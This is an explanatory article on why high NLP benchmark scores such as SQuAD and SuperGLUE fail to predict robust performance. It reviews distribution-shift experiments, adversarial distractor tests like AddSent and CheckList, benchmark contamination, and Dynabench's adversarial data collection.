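# Why high benchmark scores in natural language processing fail to predict robust real-world performance

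## What a benchmark score measures and how far it carries over to new text

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to work with human language, such as programs that answer questions about a document, sort product reviews into good and bad, or translate. Most of these programs are now language models, which learn from very large amounts of text instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To find out which of two models is better at a task, researchers test both on a benchmark, a fixed dataset with a scoring rule. Laboratories can compare results because every model is given the same questions and scored the same way.

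People also use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on new text. Someone who sees that a model got 95 out of 100 on a reading test will tend to expect roughly 95 on other reading, such as newspaper archives or customer complaints. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argued that this expectation no longer held. They claimed that models with superhuman benchmark scores "fail on simple challenge examples and falter in real-world scenarios", and they introduced a web platform where people write test questions against a live model. They attributed much of the problem to accidental statistical patterns that made the benchmarks too easy. Judging their claim requires knowing what goes into a score, and SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is a good example because so many people have analyzed it.

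### What goes into a SQuAD score

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank (a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page). The articles were split into paragraphs and given to crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online. A worker had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the text that answers each one. For a paragraph explaining that precipitation is condensed water vapor that falls under gravity, one question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the highlighted answer is "gravity". A model receives the paragraph and the question and has to pick out the same text. The dataset contains 107,785 question-answer pairs.

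The team then randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to checking a model during development, and 10% to a held-out test set, which is kept out of training but drawn from the same source as the training examples. Because the test articles are different, a model cannot pass by memorizing training answers. But every test paragraph still comes from Wikipedia, and every test question was written by a worker following the same instructions.

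SQuAD has two scoring rules. Exact match counts the answers that are identical to a reference answer. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the words of the predicted answer overlap with those of the correct one. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model picks "monsoon trough". The scoring ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", which leaves four words in the reference and two in the prediction, both of them shared. Precision, the share of predicted words that are right, is 2/2. Recall, the share of reference words that the prediction caught, is 2/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

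$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 67$$

Exact match gives the same answer a score of zero. When several workers answered a question, F1 compares the model's answer with each of theirs and keeps the highest score. A model's benchmark score is its average over all questions.

### Saturation, and what "superhuman" meant

The best model Rajpurkar and colleagues built in 2016, a fairly simple statistical classifier, scored 51.0 F1, compared with 86.8 for humans. By 2020, the XLNet model had scored 95.1.

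Other benchmarks became saturated faster, meaning that top models scored too high for the benchmark to separate them. GLUE, a suite of nine language-understanding tasks, came out in 2018, and its creators wrote that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". In early July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, against an estimated 87.1 for humans, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). Kiela and colleagues describe GLUE as saturated within a year. But models did much worse than people on GLUE's diagnostic set, which consists of sentence pairs written by experts to test particular points of language. The models' answers had a correlation of 0.42 with the correct labels, compared with 0.80 for people.

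SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with eight tasks chosen to be harder. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, recall that the organizers had to leave out most of the tasks other researchers offered because BERT, Google's 2018 language model, already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. Less than two years after SuperGLUE's release, a model passed its human baseline. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, recorded Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3 and the human baseline at 89.8, but noted that the score was an average, so DeBERTa had not necessarily outperformed people on every task.

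*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how human baselines were set. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score comes from 100 test questions, while the models answered all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, those 100 are 3% of the test. Workers on ReCoRD, a news-reading task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour. For the first version of SQuAD, the human score came from marking one crowdworker's answer against the answers of the others, and the recommended pace was five questions in two minutes.

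Rajpurkar and colleagues noticed that people lost points on SQuAD mostly over where to trim a phrase, as with the monsoon trough, and seldom over what the answer was. A model can learn the trimming habits from tens of thousands of training examples, but a crowdworker with no feedback has little chance to. The size of this effect shows in the published human scores, which differ a great deal. The original paper reports 86.8 F1, and *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives 91.2. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions themselves, after practicing on 500 others and checking their answers, and averaged 95.1. XLNet, the best SQuAD model, also scored 95.1, so its lead over humans was about eight points, about four, or zero, depending on which human score is used.

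Bowman and Dahl describe another way for a model to outscore people without reading any better. Some questions have no single right answer. Most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some pedants and regulators say it does. A person taking the test reports their own view, while a model can learn from the training set which answer people usually give and predict that. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a fifth of the questions and agree on the rest, and the majority answer is marked correct. An average individual then scores 92, and a model that always predicts the majority answer scores 100. Taking a vote among five people, as SuperGLUE did for most tasks, raises the human score only to about 94.

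The figure of one fifth in that example is plausible. Bowman and Dahl cite research that found 20% of examples significantly ambiguous across several datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In Natural Questions, a benchmark built from Google searches, 36% of short-answer annotations differed significantly from the majority answer.

### Splitting the gap between two tests

A weak human baseline spoils the comparison with people. It leaves open whether the model's own score carries over to other text, which is the question Miller and colleagues set out to answer by experiment. Call the old test set $S$ and the source it came from $D$, where $D$ stands for all the examples that SQuAD's procedure could have produced. A new test set $S'$ comes from a source $D'$, possibly a different one. Write $L$ for the loss, the amount by which a model falls short (100 minus its F1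 will do). Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

This is true by simple cancellation. It is useful because the terms have different causes.

- The adaptivity gap, $L_S - L_D$, comes from reusing a test. Teams submit a model, look at the score and keep whatever raised it, and after a few years of this their models may suit those particular test questions better than they suit Wikipedia questions in general.
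- The distribution gap, $L_D - L_{D'}$, comes from changing the source. It is the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the kind of input a model was tested on and the kind it meets later.
- The generalization gap, $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$, is the luck of the draw in the new sample. With thousands of questions it is small, around ±0.6 F1 on one of the new test sets.

Nobody can observe $L_D$ directly, but an experiment can hold some of the terms near zero. Miller and colleagues recreated SQuAD's data collection procedure, using the original code where they could get it and the same instructions, worker qualifications and pay (adjusted for inflation). They applied it to fresh Wikipedia articles as they stood in mid-2016, New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each of the four new sets had roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions. They then ran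 more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on all four, in the exact configurations the teams had submitted.

The new Wikipedia test set draws on the same source as the old one, so it isolates the adaptivity gap, the part of a score that comes from tuning models to the old test. Models lost 1.5 F1 points on average. If years of such tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have improved on the old test while leveling off on the new one, but this pattern did not appear. XLNet lost 2.7 points, but so did the human test-takers, who had never tuned to the old test, so its larger drop need not indicate overfitting.

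The models' F1 scores fell on text from other sources, by an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Human scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points.

| F1 score | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
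| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

In XLNet's row, the loss rises from 4.9 on SQuAD to 18.3 on Amazon, a gap of 13.4 points. New Wikipedia text accounts for 2.7 of those points, so about 10.7 come from the change of source. The same subtraction for humans leaves 0.3 points, so people could still answer the questions about kitchen reviews.

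When each model's score on a new test set is plotted against its SQuAD score, the points fall close to a straight line. The slopes are 0.92 for new Wikipedia, 1.02 for the New York Times, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon, and the lines account for between 89% and 99% of the variation among models. A slope of 1.36 means that one extra point on SQuAD went with 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews, so better models also lost less on the reviews: AllenNLP BiDAF fell by 21.0 points and BERT-Large by 11.9. Work on SQuAD was also producing real improvement on text that nobody had been optimizing for.

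SQuAD scores predicted how models would rank on new text well, but predicted their actual scores badly. Someone choosing a model to read product reviews in 2020 could sensibly have relied on the leaderboard, but BERT's score fell from 92.7 on SQuAD to 80.8 on Amazon reviews. The ranking did not always hold either, since XLNet came first on SQuAD but fifth on Amazon. On the New York Times, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match, while a close variant did not. Miller and colleagues found that unusual punctuation characters did not explain this drop.

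They could not explain the size of the drops either. They sorted the questions by answer type, by how differently the question and passage were phrased, and by the reasoning required, but differences in the mix of questions explained little of the loss. Training on more varied data helped some models. Delphi, trained on six question-answering datasets, scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many others with similar training stayed near it.

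### Whether the pattern holds for large language models

All of these models date from 2016 to 2020, and they had trained on SQuAD's own training set. A large language model trains on a sizable part of the web and then answers questions on almost any task, often with no training for the particular benchmark. The closest counterpart to the straight-line result for such models comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They took over 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) and compared the loss on one dataset with the loss on another. Loss here reflects how low a probability the model gave to the correct text. The two were related by a shifted power law,

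$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses a model can reach on each dataset given what it trained on, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. With $\kappa = 1$ this is a straight line. Model size and design hardly moved the curve. Changing the pretraining data, the bulk text a model first learns from, moved it a lot.

That helps with prediction among models trained on the same data. Rival commercial models usually were not, so there is no reason to expect them to share a curve. The evidence is also limited because the models the team trained itself were tiny, at around 420 million parameters, and because a model's loss can be predictable when its score is not. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, one model's loss followed the curve closely while its answers never beat guessing.

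A model's good performance on text from one unfamiliar source is weak evidence that it will do well on text from another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tracked their scores on seven test sets from other sources. They subtracted the part of each score that the model's performance on the familiar source would predict, then checked whether the remainders rose and fell together. The remainders did so for some pairs of test sets and moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could show either pattern depending on the model. The largest OPT model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar test set and 49.7% on another, where the expected score from guessing is 50%.

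The ranking of models seems more stable, at least when the task stays the same. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, re-ranked models using only the questions in each benchmark that did not favor one model family over another. The new rankings agreed closely with the old (correlations of 0.90 to 0.95), but models less than a point apart could swap places. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models on four commonsense benchmarks and on cleaned-up or reworded versions of them. Three of the four revisions largely kept the order. But the benchmarks consistently helped predict performance on only a few of eight other tasks that also require everyday knowledge. This is a harder test than Miller and colleagues' because the task changes along with the text.

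Language model rankings may disagree between benchmarks partly because some models have trained more on the tested tasks than others. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, notes that in image recognition, too, rankings carried over between datasets and absolute scores did not. Nobody outside a language model's developer knows what it saw in training, and a weaker model may score well only because it trained heavily on similar tasks. The essay proposes training every model on the same task data before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which rankings on two sets of math problems disagreed under direct testing but agreed much more closely after each model was trained on the task.

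The extreme case of cramming is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Miller and colleagues found three models submitted to SQuAD that had been trained directly on the public development set, which stood out because they fell off the line. Contamination has since become a larger problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, straight after pretraining, could reproduce entire test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. The near-zero adaptivity gap of 2020 is a poor guide to these models because SQuAD's test set was private, so nobody could have trained on it by downloading the web.

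## Simple inputs that high-scoring models failed

A benchmark score can mislead even when the new text comes from the same source as the benchmark. The model may have earned the score with a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer on most test examples without the skill the test is meant to require. For example, if a SQuAD question asks what year something happened, and one sentence in the paragraph contains a year and shares several words with the question, a model can usually answer correctly by picking that year, without working out what the sentence says. A model that does this will give the same answer on most SQuAD questions as one that reads the paragraph properly, so telling them apart requires inputs on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

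### Adding one misleading sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models by adding a sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. The sentence resembled the question but was about something else, so the correct answer stayed the same. For example, one paragraph included the fact that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The BiDAF model answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. It answered "Jeff Dean" after Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

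Their main procedure, AddSent, builds these sentences in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program sorts the real answer into one of 26 types and looks up a stock fake answer of the same type, in this case "Central Park".
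3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then tries the surviving versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder procedure, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

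The models that Jia and Liang tested were too stable, meaning that they missed changes that mattered. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" describe different people and years, but a model that mostly matches words will treat them as the same because they share most of their words. Researchers had already shown that image recognition models were too sensitive, since altering an image too slightly for a person to notice could change a model's answer.

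On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop occurs because AddSent keeps the worst of up to five attempts, giving a person up to five chances to make a careless mistake. On AddOneSent, the fairer comparison, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the models averaged 46.6, a loss of about 29.

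The models also appear to have relied on a shortcut. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, while people did so in only 27.3% of their failures. The BiDAF model also held up better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong.

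SQuAD scores predicted the ranking of models on AddSent less well than they did when Miller and colleagues tested models on new sources of text. The model SEDT, for example, came second on SQuAD and tenth on AddSent.

### Training the weakness away

An obvious fix is to train a model on paragraphs that contain misleading sentences. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent, which don't involve crowdworkers, on every SQuAD training example. They then trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered examples together, and another on the originals alone for comparison.

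| F1 score | Original training data | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent, sentence moved and fake answers changed | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining the model on misleading sentences doubled its score on AddSent and barely lowered its score on ordinary questions. Jia and Liang then moved the misleading sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used a different set of fake answers. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2, only about five points better than the model that had never seen a misleading sentence. They concluded that it had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

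A developer who trains a model on examples of a known weakness and then tests it on more examples made the same way will see the score rise whether or not the model has gained the missing skill. Here, a change that should not have confused a careful reader was enough to show whether the model had gained it.

### Testing one skill at a time

While AddSent tests for one weakness in one task, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing models on almost any language task. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking at its code. CheckList is a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, and who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test.

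- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. A system that rates sentiment should call "I didn't love the food" negative. The tester writes a template and a program fills it with other verbs and nouns to produce hundreds of variants.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. If a customer asks an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should leave the sentiment alone.
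- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer a known way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Each test in the grid is a small challenge set, a collection of inputs built to test one skill or weakness. In late 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests on the sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold to businesses. They also tested two research models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, after training both on SST-2, a benchmark of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The table gives failure rates in percent for three kinds of negation, with an example of each.

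| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

These failure rates don't show how often the models would err in use, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to print tests with high failure rates, and few customers write like the person in the last row. But the second row is ordinary English, and a company sorting airline reviews would encounter sentences like it.

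This weakness barely showed in the benchmark scores. About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain a negation, and on those sentences BERT scored 91.5% and RoBERTa 93.9%. A model can score this well while handling negation badly because real reviews contain many other clues. Someone who writes that a comedy isn't funny may well add that it is dull, and the word "dull" is enough to get the label right. Suppose the negation decides the answer in only one of every twelve such sentences. A model that ignored negation but got everything else right would still score about 92% on them and would lose only 1.5 points on the whole benchmark. CheckList's templates remove these other clues. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa was 2.4 points on SST-2's sentences with negation, but nearly 78 points on sentences like the one about the plane.

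Reading comprehension models also failed simple inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of BERT that scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, above two of the three published human scores. Given "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." and asked who is a writer, it answered "Aaron". It failed 67.5% of the questions of this kind, 82.9% of those about who did something first or last, and 100% of those with the negation in the question, such as "Who is not an actor?" Given its SQuAD score, if it also failed every question of the last kind there, they made up at most about 7% of the benchmark. An average over thousands of questions is a poor measure of a skill that few of them require.

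CheckList also helped people find failures they would otherwise have missed. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a BERT model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those working without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those with the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. Microsoft's sentiment team, which already had in-house tests for negation, found many new bugs in a session of about five hours.

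### Old failures cited as current ones

Researchers went on citing Jia and Liang's results for years, often without mentioning which models had failed. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objected that this misrepresented the technology. The sixteen models came from before the spread of pretraining, but a prize-winning paper from 2020 cited their failures as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman collected later results on the same tests:

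| F1 score | ReasoNet Ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

In two years, model scores rose from 39 to 69 out of 100 on AddSent and from 50 to 77 on AddOneSent. Adding one misleading sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with 3.4 points for people.

Published failures often come from outdated models, partly because studies of a model's weaknesses take time. Bowman checked ten randomly chosen analysis papers from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. A reader of the literature would therefore compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of models two or three years older. Newer models can do much better. On one set of commonsense puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, a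 later model of similar design, scored 96%. In CheckList's tests, RoBERTa, released less than a year after BERT, largely avoided BERT's failure on the sentence about the plane.

Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available model, and whether the test was designed to trick it. One of Bowman's concerns was that a company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings about bias too.

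### Distracting text and large language models

Meta tested much larger models, three sizes of Llama 3 with up to 405 billion parameters, on Jia and Liang's questions and a set that people had written to fool a model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that all three did substantially worse on these adversarial questions than on ordinary SQuAD. It plots the scores without giving exact figures, so the gap is hard to compare with Bowman's table. Meta also used PAWS, an older test made of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Models that relied on word overlap used to do badly on it, but the Llama 3 models did about as well on it as on ordinary pairs.

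*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used a method similar to AddSent, but added whole fake paragraphs to questions that require combining facts from several places. With four fake paragraphs, the F1 score of GPT-4, a 2023 model, fell from 91.1 to 77.0. The test had only 250 questions, but the drop was similar in size to XLNet's on AddOneSent, which is an easier task.

Math problems allow a similar test. Suppose Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each, making $18. Adding that five of the eggs were small doesn't change the answer, but a model that subtracts those five will answer $8. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in 2025 that irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and argued that models solve such problems by matching patterns instead of reasoning.

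Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, doubt that failing such a test proves a model relies on a shortcut. They studied Llama-3.3-70B, a model from December 2024, by copying its internal states from one problem into another and observing how the answer changed. The model appeared to strip away the story, plan the operations, fill in the numbers and then calculate. The irrelevant clause mainly disrupted the planning. When Qu and Gomes strengthened a small group of components that counteract the wrong plan, the model solved about half of the problems that the clause had made it fail. If they are right, a model can have an orderly method for solving a problem and still fail because of a distractor. The evidence that the 2017 models relied on shortcuts is stronger because it also includes where they found their wrong answers and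 what happened after retraining.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering do better, but irrelevant details have lowered their scores too. In *DAGGER* (2026), adding such details to math problems in Bangla cut the score of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from 2024, from 53.7% to 13.0%, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points. *BanglaMATH* (2025) also found that neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 was strongly robust to irrelevant details.

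In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from 2025 on eleven datasets covering document-based question answering, math, science, social bias and software tool use. They added a random document, a random chat history, or a distractor that another language model had written to resemble the question.

| Average score | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Resembles the question |
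|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

These averages exaggerate the drops somewhat because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's worst results. With an ordinary mean, Gemini would still fall from 80.2 to 57.0, a large loss that moved it from first place to second. The losses were also hard to predict from one model to the next. With distractors that resembled the question, Gemini fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on a set of questions about several documents but lost less than five points on competition math. DeepSeek lost about 13 points on the document questions and 35 on the math.

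More recent models have done much better on average, at least when the irrelevant text looks nothing like the question. In July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. The average score of GPT-5.5 never moved by more than 0.9 points, and that of GPT-5.4 by no more than 2.1. But an average can stay still while individual answers change. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it, and wrote $\Delta_i$ for the change in accuracy on question $i$. They then compared two averages over the $N$ questions:

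$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i \qquad\qquad \mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

The first measure is the change in the benchmark score. The second, instability, counts gains and losses alike. If five questions out of 100 go from always right to always wrong and another five do the opposite, the score does not change, but instability is 10%.

They also measured the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, after subtracting what chance alone would produce. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, this loss was 10.0 points for GPT-5.5, 15.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 26.2 for GPT-5.4 and 47.3 for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's score on the whole benchmark fell by only 3.6 points. The models mostly lost points on different questions, so nobody could have listed the risky ones in advance.

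This is CheckList's invariance test on a larger scale, and it matters to anyone who uses a model for one document at a time. However, the figures come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to a low level removed much of the instability, and asking the older GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 points to 6.4. Going from medium to high reasoning did not further reduce the worst losses for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Lee and colleagues found that distractors more closely related to the question led models to reason longer and answer less accurately, so the benefit of extra reasoning may depend on how relevant the distracting text looks.

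## Test sets written to fool a model: Dynabench and its critics

AddSent and CheckList test for weaknesses that their designers chose in advance. In adversarial data collection, people write examples while a model answers them, trying to make it fail, so they can find weaknesses that nobody had thought to list. Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench around this method. They wanted a benchmark that would be hard for the best models of the day and that people could extend whenever models began to do well on it.

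### How a round works

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had already tried the method on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. They collected examples in three rounds, each with the same steps.

1. A crowdworker receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that fits the label but might fool the model. One passage contrasted melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The worker had to write something definitely incorrect and chose "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
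2. The model answers at once, and the worker sees how much probability it gave each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. In this case the model wrongly answered "definitely correct".
3. Two other people check any example that fooled the model, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. For the melee weapons, one checker thought the answer was "neither", but the other two agreed with the writer.
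4. The researchers build a test set from confirmed failures. They add other examples, including ones the model got right, to the training data, then train a stronger model, and the next round begins against it.

In the first round, workers tried to fool BERT. In the next two, they faced a group of RoBERTa models, with one picked at random each turn. The share of examples confirmed as model failures fell from 18.33% in round 1 to 8.07% in round 2. In round 3, which added news, fiction and other kinds of text, it rose slightly to 8.60% overall but fell to 6.92% on Wikipedia passages alone.

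Kiela and colleagues call this share the validated model error rate, or vMER:

$$\text{vMER} = \frac{\text{model errors that other people confirmed}}{\text{all examples collected}}$$

They reported it for Dynabench's first four tasks.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | vMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
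| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

They warned that these rates are not necessarily comparable because each task had its own interface and target models. A higher rate for hate speech may mean that the task is harder, or only that its writers were more skilled. The 33.24% for inference probably describes only the newest of the four rounds. It can't be an average over all four. The first three supplied about 169,000 of the examples and had a confirmed error rate of 9.52%, so the average would have stayed near 10% even if the model had failed every example in the fourth.

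Models did far worse on these test sets than on standard ones. Kiela and colleagues wrote that models with over 90% accuracy on SNLI and MNLI, two standard inference benchmarks, could not exceed 50% on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI. The best scores that Nie and colleagues published for those rounds were 50.7% and 48.3%, both from XLNet, which had trained on examples from all three rounds. Random guessing would get 33%. RoBERTa, trained only on the two standard benchmarks, scored 25.4% and 22.1%. These models date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores are not a guide to how current models perform.

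### The case for testing the worst case

Kiela and colleagues argued that average performance is much less interesting than worst-case performance when a system does critical work and interacts with people. For example, some users will reword a post until it gets past a hate speech filter. Meta AI's launch post, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), argued that how easily people fool a model is a better indicator of its quality than a score on a fixed benchmark.

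The hate speech project offers some support. The team trained RoBERTa on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements, hired and trained analysts to write posts that the model would misjudge, and retrained it after every round. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models tested in the HateCheck paper. Training on the analysts' posts therefore helped on examples from outside the project, although HateCheck is also a challenge set, not a sample of ordinary posts.

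However, a fooling rate depends on the writers as well as the model. Nie and colleagues noted that a falling rate shows that the model has improved only if the writers stay equally good and the passages equally hard. A writer with ten tries will find a bad case, but probably not the worst one.

### Objections and replies

People trying to fool a model may write things that nobody would otherwise write. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged this risk. In the sentiment project, they found that workers wrote more varied sentences when they edited a line from a real review than when they started from nothing. They also recommended mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably text people had written for some other purpose, so that a benchmark covers both the average and the worst case.

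A test set may also reflect the quirks of the model that people wrote it against. For the fourth inference round, the team used two models with different designs, which makes it harder to build a test around one model's quirks. They could not include future models, but they thought existing ones were probably good enough, taken together, for their failures to be informative about later ones. They said they had no guarantee of this. They also worried that writers would target each new model's latest weakness while models lost the ability to handle old ones, so they advised testing on every past round and on good fixed test sets as well.

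Changing the questions makes it hard to compare this year's score with last year's. Kiela and colleagues replied that machine translation researchers already accept this, since their yearly competition uses new text and nobody treats a 2014 score as comparable to one from 2016. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) later offered a better answer, describing how developers could upload their models to Dynabench instead of just reporting scores. When task organizers added a new dataset, the platform automatically ran all the uploaded models on it. This makes old and new models comparable, but only if their developers upload them.

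The method is also expensive. An example for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. The average time per confirmed failure rose from 199 seconds in round 1 to 355 in round 2. Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool, but they were betting that adversarial benchmarks would last long enough to be worth the money.

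### When a test consists of one model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl made the more basic argument that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They were concerned with adversarial filtering, which keeps only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong.

Suppose models A and B each answer 98% of 10,000 inputs correctly, and their errors are independent. Someone builds a test from A's 200 errors. A scores 0%. B's chance of being wrong on any of these inputs is still 2%, so it misses about four and scores about 98%. If the test came from B's errors instead, the scores would be reversed. In general, if $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of inputs that each model gets wrong, B's score on A's errors is

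$$1 - \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A|}$$

which depends on how many of A's mistakes B shares. A third model that is right on only 90% of all inputs, again with independent errors, would score about 90% on this test and beat A easily, despite making five times as many mistakes.

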